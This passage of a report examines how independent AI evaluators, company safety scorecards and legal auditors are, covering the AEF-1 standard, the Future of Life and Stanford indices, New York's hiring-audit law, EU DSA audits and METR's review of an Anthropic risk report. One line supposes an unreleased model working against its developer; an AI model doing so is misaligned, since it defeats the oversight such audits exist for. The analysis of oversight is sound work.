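- The evaluator protects sensitive information and explains whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

The Forum reported in September that METR, Transluce and SecureBio had already begun using the AEF-1 standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among the standard's authors. The evaluators therefore helped set the criteria for their own independence, which is another case of the self-reference problem, this time with the evaluator as the party being measured.

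Bak-Coleman complains that the standard ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields, that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, and that it runs to about 19 pages. The policy that medical journal editors use is about a page long. Bak-Coleman's more specific criticisms are easier to test, because readers can check whether the standard's wording covers a particular tie.

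| Tie | What AEF-1 covers | What Bak-Coleman thinks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and talks about a future job |
| Competitors' stakes | Disclosure of shares that a competitor holds in the evaluator | A ban on control by a competitor |
| Relatives | Shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly | Shares that other relatives hold |
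| Donors | Control of the evaluator by the company it is evaluating | Donors' own stakes in AI companies |
| Future access | The access needed for the current evaluation | The fear of losing access to the next model |

Bak-Coleman is right that the question about jobs is too narrow. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. A similar question would have covered Cunningham's move from OpenAI, which the AEF-1 checklist for the Frontier Risk Report omits. AEF-1 also has a general rule that the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". On any natural reading, that covers talks about a job, and METR did disclose the talks with Anthropic elsewhere in its report, even though the checklist's question about jobs didn't cover them. But the general rule relies on the evaluator to decide what is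 relevant, so a specific question would be safer.

The criticism about competitors is also correct. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic could in principle control an organisation that assesses OpenAI, if the organisation disclosed Anthropic's shares. Disclosure would at least let readers treat harsh findings about OpenAI with some care, but it is a much weaker protection than a ban.

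Bak-Coleman imagines a man who starts an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to found an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. None of the checklist's specific questions would cover any of this, and the provision on spouses and dependants doesn't include the father or sister. But the brother would plainly break the general rule if he didn't disclose these ties, so the example shows that the checklist is bad more than that the standard permits the arrangement.

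The standard is weakest on donors. An evaluator can easily list its donors but may not know what they own, particularly if the money passes through a foundation and then a research institute, as METR's did. A small nonprofit can't force a billionaire to disclose shareholdings, but it could ask for a declaration of them before accepting a large gift and report a refusal.

Disclosure does little to address an evaluator's interest in future access. Nearly every evaluator that works with unreleased models would have to disclose that it hopes the company will invite it back, so the disclosure wouldn't help a reader decide which evaluator to believe. METR's description of the decisions it made to preserve its relationships is more useful, but none of the AEF-1 passages that Bak-Coleman quotes call for one.

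### How evaluators can answer their critics

People at AI companies and in safety research told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good argument for hiring people like Cunningham, but it doesn't show that they have to assess their former employers. METR could send a former OpenAI researcher to Anthropic instead. If that researcher still owned OpenAI shares, they would have a financial stake in Anthropic's competitor, so some people could evaluate neither company until they sold their shares. In a field this small, a strict rule against both kinds of conflict might exclude many qualified people. Evaluators would then have to choose between more conflicts and less expertise, and it isn't obvious that readers should always prefer fewer conflicts.

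Evaluators can also point out that critics found many of these ties in the evaluators' own publications. METR published the job talks, its social ties and its reasons for offering silent exits, and Bak-Coleman and Gyges both used those statements to criticise it. An organisation with something to hide would have written less. Gyges praises METR's candour but rejects its claim to independence, and the two positions are consistent because admitting to a conflict doesn't remove it. Still, if critics punish every admission, other evaluators may disclose less.

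Evaluators that follow AEF-1 may not accept money that depends on their findings. This rule stops a company from openly buying a good result, but the company can still reward a friendly evaluator by inviting it back.

The best support for METR's independence is its criticism of Anthropic. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in one review, and in another it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning line. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would probably have softened both findings. These findings show that METR's ties don't prevent it from criticising Anthropic, but not whether it would have been harsher without those ties. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report suggests that it might have been harsher on smaller points.

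Gyges also objects that METR's staff of about 35 can't watch a company with thousands of employees. METR could partly fix this by hiring more people. At $500,000 per person per year, its $71 million would pay for 142 person-years of work. But the new staff would still need Anthropic's permission to enter the building, and many of the best candidates would come from AI companies.

METR could fairly easily adopt one of Gyges's suggestions, which is to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. Because METR would be paying the firm, the firm would have the usual incentives to please its client, but its staff would probably have no friends at Anthropic and no interest in testing the next Claude model. The firm could also apply METR's reasonable-person test as an outsider.

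## How independent are the scorecards that grade AI companies?

METR needs an AI company's permission to study an unreleased model, but anyone can grade a company on what it publishes, and several groups do. The companies didn't hire these raters and can't dismiss them after a bad grade. But the raters get most of their evidence from the companies and have interests of their own.

### Who sets the questions and who grades the answers

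The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to governance. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute its largest donation in 2021, in cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The institute chooses the companies and indicators, gathers the evidence and picks a panel of seven outside experts. The panelists decide how much each indicator counts and give letter grades in the domains they know best. The institute averages the grades within each domain, then averages the domains. Companies can add to the public evidence by answering a survey, but the published method includes no stage for contesting a grade.

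Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much companies reveal about their large general-purpose models. It is produced by the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which is part of HAI, an institute funded by industry and other donors. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The team wrote the indicators and had outside researchers review them. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company then saw its provisional scores and had a week to respond, after which scores rose by 9.7 points on average.

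SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, grades each AI company on a single document, the safety framework that explains how the company will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that SaferAI adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. SaferAI gives a company 0% for a principle its framework doesn't mention, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI publishes a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so a company can at least point to the exact line it disputes.

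The table gives the latest results from the two broader ratings.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Answered the survey | Transparency Index, December 2025 | Wrote its own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | 46 | No |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | 35 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (Google) | C (2.01) | Yes | 41 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | 31 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Yes | Not scored | – |
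| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | No | 26 | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | No | 14 | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | 32 | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No | 18 | No |

Stanford also gave IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 and Midjourney 14.

The average Transparency Index score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Stanford HAI announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 indicators in 2025 were new, the team had made several others stricter, and it scored a different set of companies. But some of the decline is real. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.

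### From a company's statement to a score

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, shows how the team scored each of OpenAI's answers. The third indicator covers what program a company uses to collect web pages and how website owners can refuse. OpenAI answered that its crawler is called GPTBot and that owners can keep it out through robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid, or by blocking its published internet addresses. As evidence, OpenAI cited one of its own articles. The scoring rule requires the crawler's name and an opt-out method. The scorers found both and gave OpenAI one point, one of its 35 points in total.

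OpenAI received the point on the scorecard for publishing a policy. The scoring did not require anyone to test whether GPTBot stays away from sites that block it, so readers need other evidence to know whether the policy works.

OpenAI got no point for the first indicator, about how it acquires training data. It repeated a sentence from its system card that mentions the public internet, outside partners, users, human trainers and researchers. The team had listed seven possible methods and asked which ones the company used. The scorers decided that OpenAI had described some methods without making clear exactly which ones it used. Their decision is defensible but strict, since the sentence seems to cover three or four of the seven.

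### Writing to fit the indicators

Companies received a sample answer for every indicator. The sample for the indicator on acquiring training data is two sentences long, and OpenAI could probably have earned that point by rearranging what it had already said and adding whether it trains on AI-generated data. IBM, which got the highest score in the index's history, wrote almost all its answers in the format of the samples.

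Companies that write their disclosures with Stanford's indicators in mind aren't necessarily gaming the scorecard. If Stanford's aim is to get companies to disclose more, it presumably wants them to do this. In the 2024 edition of the scorecard, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. IBM revealed things that hardly any other company does, such as that its model cost about $10 million to build.

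It is a problem if a company can earn a point without telling readers much. One indicator covers what companies pay for licensed data. Wan and colleagues generally award a point when a company says a contract forbids it to disclose the information. A company that puts a secrecy clause in all its licensing contracts could therefore earn the point without revealing any prices.

A company can probably raise its SaferAI rating more easily, because it can rewrite its framework without changing anything else. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. They acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that companies may not do what their documents promise. Still, outsiders can hold a company to a written promise. The AI Safety Index panel criticised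 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause development, which would have been hard to notice if the pledges had never been published.

### Companies that don't answer

All five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey outranked the four that didn't, with an average score of 1.83 against 0.58. Part of this gap exists because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Companies can also use the survey to describe policies they haven't published, such as whistleblower protections.

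But companies with good practices also have more reason to answer the survey. Z.ai answered it and finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which didn't. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey. Not responding may have contributed to the fall, but the panel had also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

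Answers to the survey are hard to verify. In an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had commissioned independent tests of a model before releasing it. xAI said no. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, ticked yes but wrote that it intended to share the model with organisations it preferred not to name. A panel member who accepted both answers would have given Zhipu more credit than xAI, even though Zhipu's answer was vaguer.

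In the Transparency Index, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports Stanford compiled from public sources averaged 25. Wan and colleagues suggest that the seven supplied information nobody else could have found, and that they may also be more open companies. To separate the two explanations, the team looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its terms of use. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group does seem somewhat more open, but much of the overall gap probably comes from the extra information. Anthropic let Stanford compile its report, though it commented on the draft, and still scored higher than four of the seven companies that wrote their own.

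A low score for silence is fair in a transparency rating, because Stanford is trying to measure how much companies disclose. It is harder to justify in a safety rating, since Mistral may have safeguards it has never described. But if the panel assumed the best about companies that stay silent, a company with poor safeguards would do better by saying nothing.

### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to regulate AI. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal safety rules, according to its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Low grades for AI companies help that campaign more than high grades would. The index's indicators include whether a company supports safety regulation and whether it has endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence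 until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its own projects.

If the ten indicators in that domain counted equally, endorsing the statement could raise a company's overall score by up to 0.07. That is small, but OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in its discussion of the results. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so a difference of 0.02 determines whether the company appears to have got worse.

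The Future of Life Institute's main protection against bias is its panel. The institute says that the members volunteered and that it chose them partly because they had no conflicts of interest. They include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who founded an AI safety institute in Beijing. But the institute chooses the questions and collects the evidence that the panel judges, so it still controls the test. One member, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether campaigners graded more harshly than academics. If all seven members graded every domain and one gave a company a full letter less than the others did, the company's score would fall by 0.14 points. In practice, fewer members grade each domain, so one harsh grader could lower the score more.

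Bias from campaigning would probably lower all the grades more than it would change their order, whereas a financial tie could favour one company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Anthropic ranked first. But Elon Musk was an early donor to the institute, and his company xAI got an F. Anthropic also ranked first in SaferAI's rating, so Tallinn's investment isn't needed to explain its position.

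Wan and colleagues disclosed their personal ties in some detail. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions. The disclosure gives Klyman's start date but not when talks about the job began. Bak-Coleman found the same gap in the evaluators' AEF-1 checklist. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which sells access to open models, and the index gives companies one point out of 100 for releasing a model's weights. That is a weak reason to suspect bias, but readers should know about it.

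The team also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude to search for information about the six companies without their own reports, including Anthropic. Team members reviewed everything the agent found. They could have avoided questions about the agent's independence by using another company's model to research Anthropic.

HAI's corporate donors can create a conflict of interest through their gifts to the university, even for authors with no company ties of their own. The best safeguard is that Stanford publishes its rules, the companies' answers and the scorers' reasons, so a sceptic can rescore any company. SaferAI offers a similar check. Its stake in the results is partly intellectual, because its criteria come from a risk-management framework that its founder, Siméon Campos, helped to develop. A company with a sound but different approach might score badly, even with the reasons published.

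### Do the ratings agree?

The AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index have eight companies in common and rank them in a similar order. The rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI and Google in the next two places.

The two rankings differ most on DeepSeek, which comes fourth of the eight in Stanford's ranking and seventh in the other. DeepSeek releases its models' weights and explains a good deal about how it built them, so it does well on Stanford's questions about design and computing. But Stanford gives it no credit for disclosures about monitoring its models after release, and it has no published safety framework. Both rankings could be right, because a company can be careless with a model even if it is open about it.

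The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both raters depend heavily on what companies write about themselves, so a company with a good policy team can score well with both. The AI Safety Index panel also considered results from two of Stanford's safety benchmarks. Stanford scored models from around May 2025, while the panel's evidence extends about a year later, so some of the disagreement may reflect real changes during that time.

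SaferAI's ratings allow a closer comparison, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the safety frameworks domain but left the grading to the panel. Anthropic came first both times, but SaferAI gave its framework 34%, while the panel gave it a B-, or roughly two-thirds of the maximum. Anthropic had revised the framework in between, but the panel thought the revision had weakened its commitment to pause. The gap is therefore probably mostly due to the raters' different standards. A hospital that saw only the B- would think much better of Anthropic's framework than one that saw only the 34%.

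## What do AI laws require of auditors, and has it worked?

AI companies can refuse to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, as four of the nine did, but some laws require companies to hire an independent auditor. New York City passed the first such law for commercial AI systems in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023.

### Hiring software in New York

Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio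 below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if the published ratio is very low.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. It excludes anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool being audited. It also excludes anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor, or has a direct or significant indirect financial interest in either. Someone who left the vendor shortly before the audit, or who hopes to join it soon after, could still qualify if they hadn't worked on the tool. The audit fee presumably doesn't count as a financial interest, since otherwise no paid auditor would qualify.

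The employer chooses the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) criticized the city's proposal for not specifying how to select or vet an auditor. It also described an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, which helped frame the auditors' questions.

The employer also decides whether the law applies. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software, and only the one that gives its score more weight than interviews would need an audit.

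*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, during the law's first months, 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job-seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider can't tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because some may use no such tool or have decided that theirs doesn't count. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

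Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. A lawyer might well advise this, because a published ratio of 0.6 would help a plaintiff in a discrimination lawsuit, and the lawsuit could cost much more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

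Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If all 60 with good results publish and only four of the other 40 do, about 6% of the published audits will show a problem, although 40% of the tools have one. Readers would underestimate how common the problem is even if every auditor were independent and honest.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) searched for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116. It found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although almost all of them use software to track job applicants.

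Missing data also made many of the audits hard to interpret. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 43 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.86. But if another 50 applicants who didn't state their sex were all women, and 15 of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often have hidden a ratio below 0.8.

The city did little to catch such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review of the law's enforcement that the New York state comptroller published in December 2025. The city department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline,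 75% of the calls never reached the department. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the audit rules in Article 37. The platform pays for the audit, and must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor rates the platform's compliance as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After any rating other than "positive", the platform has a month to set out what it will change or explain why it won't.

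In the year before an audit, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters audited, and it must promise not to sell any in the year after. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. These limits resemble those on financial auditors, but the ban on other services is fairly narrow. A firm that audits a platform's child-safety measures could presumably still advise it on tax. The EU's detailed audit rules, on EUR-Lex, define the auditor as an organisation "that the audited provider has contracted", so the platform also chooses its auditor.

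Three big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The reports came out at the end of 2024. Holznagel read most of them and found them long, repetitive and unambitious (*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025).

Part of the trouble was the self-reference problem, since the platforms helped to set the criteria for their own legally required audits. The DSA often uses phrases such as "without undue delay", which someone has to interpret. When EY audited Facebook, it agreed with Meta that it would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. It used Meta's own definitions where they existed, such as 72 hours for dealing with some user complaints.

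EY's audit of YouTube also gives no opinion on the design or operation of the platform's algorithms, and KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn contain similar statements. These algorithms determine what users see, and the DSA specifically requires platforms to assess the risks from them.

The auditors had some reason to be cautious. The duty to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or children, was new and had no settled benchmarks, and a private firm might misread it. Holznagel replies that an auditor can't judge compliance with a law without deciding what the law means, and that disagreements between auditors would help everyone work out its meaning.

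Auditors also declined to judge many duties that the European Commission, which enforces the DSA on the largest platforms, was already investigating. EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. The firms argued that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. An industry group that both firms belong to had recommended this approach. Holznagel sees no basis for it in Article 37, and Albert suspects that the firms feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

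### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X, went against the industry group's advice and judged X's handling of systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating the same subject. It was the only auditor in the first round to give a negative opinion on the duties concerning those risks. FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected them. X told FTI that it had done a separate assessment of the risks from data, but never provided it.

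X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because the Commission might interpret the law differently. It hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to the industry group and gave no opinion on duties under investigation.

X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and some EU audit laws require companies to do so periodically. Of the other platforms in the original 19, only AliExpress switched after the first round. But none of the others had received a negative opinion on systemic risks, so they had less reason to switch. Article 37 prevents a platform from keeping a friendly auditor for more than ten years, but still allows it to drop a critical one after a year.

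FTI has also kept a client after a bad result, so an auditor can evidently give a harsh verdict to the company that hires and pays it without being replaced the next year. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), FTI found in the third round that Pornhub didn't comply with its duty to protect minors, for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would create privacy risks and drive people to less safe sites.

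### The auditors' results and the Commission's

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* gives the overall results of the first two rounds, based on an analysis by KPMG.

| Opinions on individual obligations | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, auditors gave nineteen platforms at least one negative opinion, so they don't approve everything their clients do. KPMG found that negative opinions were most common on content moderation duties.

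Negative opinions may have dropped because platforms are obeying the law better, or because auditors declined to rate more duties. Each column adds up to 100%, so the figures apparently leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. If auditors rate 100 duties and find 11 failures, then decline to rate five of those 11 the following year, the share of negative opinions falls from 11% to about 6% even if the platforms have changed nothing. KPMG is also one of the auditors whose work the figures describe.

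The European Commission has found serious breaches at some of the platforms where auditors withheld judgment. AliExpress was one of four platforms whose first auditor gave no opinion on their main duties on systemic risk. The Commission has since fined it €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In November 2026 the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the DSA, but it has not yet made a final decision.

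The Chinese marketplaces AliExpress and Temu account for 86% of the €870 million in fines under the DSA so far, according to Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*. Temu was one of two platforms whose audit reports didn't appear with the others in late 2025.

The comparison is a little unfair to the auditors, who have to cover every duty each year, while the Commission can spend years on a few. The Commission began investigating X in December 2023. Two years later it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges and poor transparency, but its investigation of systemic risks was still open. FTI had published its criticisms on that subject a year before the fine. An auditor willing to give an opinion can therefore tell the public about a problem long before the regulator decides.

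OpenAI will soon have to hire a DSA auditor, because in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The audit should examine how ChatGPT affects matters such as elections, minors and mental health. It probably won't reveal much about whether an unreleased model works against its developer.

### Outside assessment under the EU's AI Act

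The AI Act requires outside checks for few systems. It classes AI used in hiring, education, credit and several other areas as high-risk, but the company that makes such a system normally assesses it itself. New York requires outside audits for some hiring tools that the Act lets their makers assess.

The main exceptions are biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, and AI in products such as medical devices. The maker of a biometric system needs an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body, unless it fully follows official technical standards. AI in a medical device needs one if medical device law already requires an outside assessment.

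National authorities approve and monitor the notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the company, of the company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk systems, or do consulting work that might conflict with its judgement. These rules are stricter on ties to competitors than AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. Accenture promotes and uses Claude, so it would probably fail a similar test if the Act applied one to Anthropic's evaluators.

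The company still pays, and it can usually choose any notified body approved for the work. But the Act makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. The company must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another body, and notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they refuse. For biometric systems meant for the police or immigration authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead.

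These rules have no track record yet. They were due to apply to biometric and other listed uses from August 2026, and to products from August 2027. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments negotiated in 2026, moves those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. The Act requires companies to test the most powerful of these models for systemic risks but lets them do the testing themselves. The Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company has no say in who they are.

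The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further than the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the law, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The company makes that comparison itself, at least at first, though an outsider might notice unexpected abilities in the new model that the company missed. It can also skip the evaluation if it has searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and can't find anyone qualified. This second exemption is understandable because there are few evaluators, but the company decides who is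 qualified. If it uses this exemption, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself to the Commission's AI Office.

The code also requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers. At the highest, they can also study its internals, retrain it and see detailed information about how the company built it. What an evaluation finds could depend on which level evaluators get, yet a company could plausibly call either of these "appropriate". The time evaluators get also matters. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet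 4.5.

### California and New York State

California's SB 53 has applied to the developers of the most powerful AI models since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, and it sets no standard for their independence.

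SB 53 could still give voluntary promises some legal force. A developer has to follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If Anthropic wrote its promise of employee-like access for evaluators into its framework, California could sue the company for breaking that promise. But Anthropic could rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

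New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't require an outside audit either. *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) reports that by August 2026 state and federal lawmakers were proposing to use third-party auditors.

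### Independence rules when the company still hires

Neither Holznagel nor Albert accuses EY or KPMG of breaking Article 37's limits on fees and other services. The auditors could meet those limits and still accept Meta's definitions or decline to judge TikTok. In New York, an auditor with no ties to an employer could find that the employer's software was biased, and the employer could choose not to publish the report. Rules about the auditor's ties do little to fix these problems, because they leave the company in control of the criteria, the publication or the next contract.

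The rules still have some use. Without them, X could have hired a firm that had helped design its moderation system, or offered BDO a bonus for a positive opinion. Article 37 also forces platforms to publish their audits, which is how outsiders learned about FTI's criticisms and X's response to them. Local Law 144 requires publication too, but New York didn't check whether employers with bad results were complying.

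Under the DSA, the same platforms also pay a yearly supervisory fee to the Commission, but they can't choose a different regulator. The Commission has since fined platforms in areas where auditors gave no opinion. It has legal powers that no auditor has, so how it is paid can't fully explain the difference. But a company that dislikes the Commission's findings has to challenge them in court, while X could change auditors by hiring BDO.

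On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how well the DSA is working, including what part outside groups should play in enforcing it. The Commission could use the review to tell auditors that they must still assess duties under investigation. Unless the law changes, OpenAI will choose ChatGPT's first DSA auditor, and it can choose a different one the following year.

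## Can an evaluator paid or owned by a company hold it to account?

X and Pornhub both paid FTI Consulting, which still reported that neither fully complied with the Digital Services Act. Meta paid EY, which gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations. Both firms depended on their clients, so readers need a way to decide how much to believe each kind of verdict. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief given new evidence, is a good starting point.

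Suppose 80 of every 100 AI companies keep their safety commitments. A sound auditor passes 95% of the companies that comply and mistakenly passes 20% of those that don't. It therefore passes 76 compliant companies and 4 non-compliant ones, so a reader can be 95% confident that a company that passes complies. A compromised auditor passes 99% of the compliant companies and 80% of the rest, or about 79 and 16. A pass from this auditor raises the reader's confidence from 80% to only about 83%.

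| Auditor | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail | Non-compliant companies caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95% | 20% | 16 |
| Compromised | 83% | 17% | 4 |

A fail from the compromised auditor is slightly stronger evidence against a company than a fail from the sound auditor, because an auditor that wants to please its clients hardly ever fails a good company. A dependent auditor's adverse findings therefore keep their value, although its reassurance loses most of its value. However, the compromised auditor passes 16 of the 20 bad companies, so its readers will rarely see an adverse finding.

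Readers can also use an auditor's verdicts to judge the auditor. If a reader thinks an auditor is equally likely to be sound or compromised, one fail should raise the chance that it's sound to about 81%. Ten straight passes should instead lower it from 50% to about 15%. An auditor could exploit this by complaining loudly about small things, so the subject of its criticism matters too.

### METR's review of the February 2026 report

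In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR took no fee but depended on Anthropic for access, so the review is a fair test of whether an evaluator that depends on a company will criticize it.

Most of the criticism concerned the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic had mainly relied on. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey's key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have picked that answer, so 16 such answers can't show that the risk is very low.

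Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. Going back only to the worried staff can bias a survey even if every conversation is fair. Suppose two of the five worried people and two of the other eleven had misread the question. Correcting all four mistakes would leave five worried people, but correcting only the first two would leave three.

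METR also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow. AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing everyone, for example by running all the experiments while people still chose the overall direction.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but didn't, and it redacted nothing. It planned to change its own report to make clear that one person hadn't answered directly and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. METR wrote an updated review without its complaints about those two points, published both versions and recommended the original. Both versions kept the objections to the survey's design, because rewording the report couldn't change the design of a finished survey.

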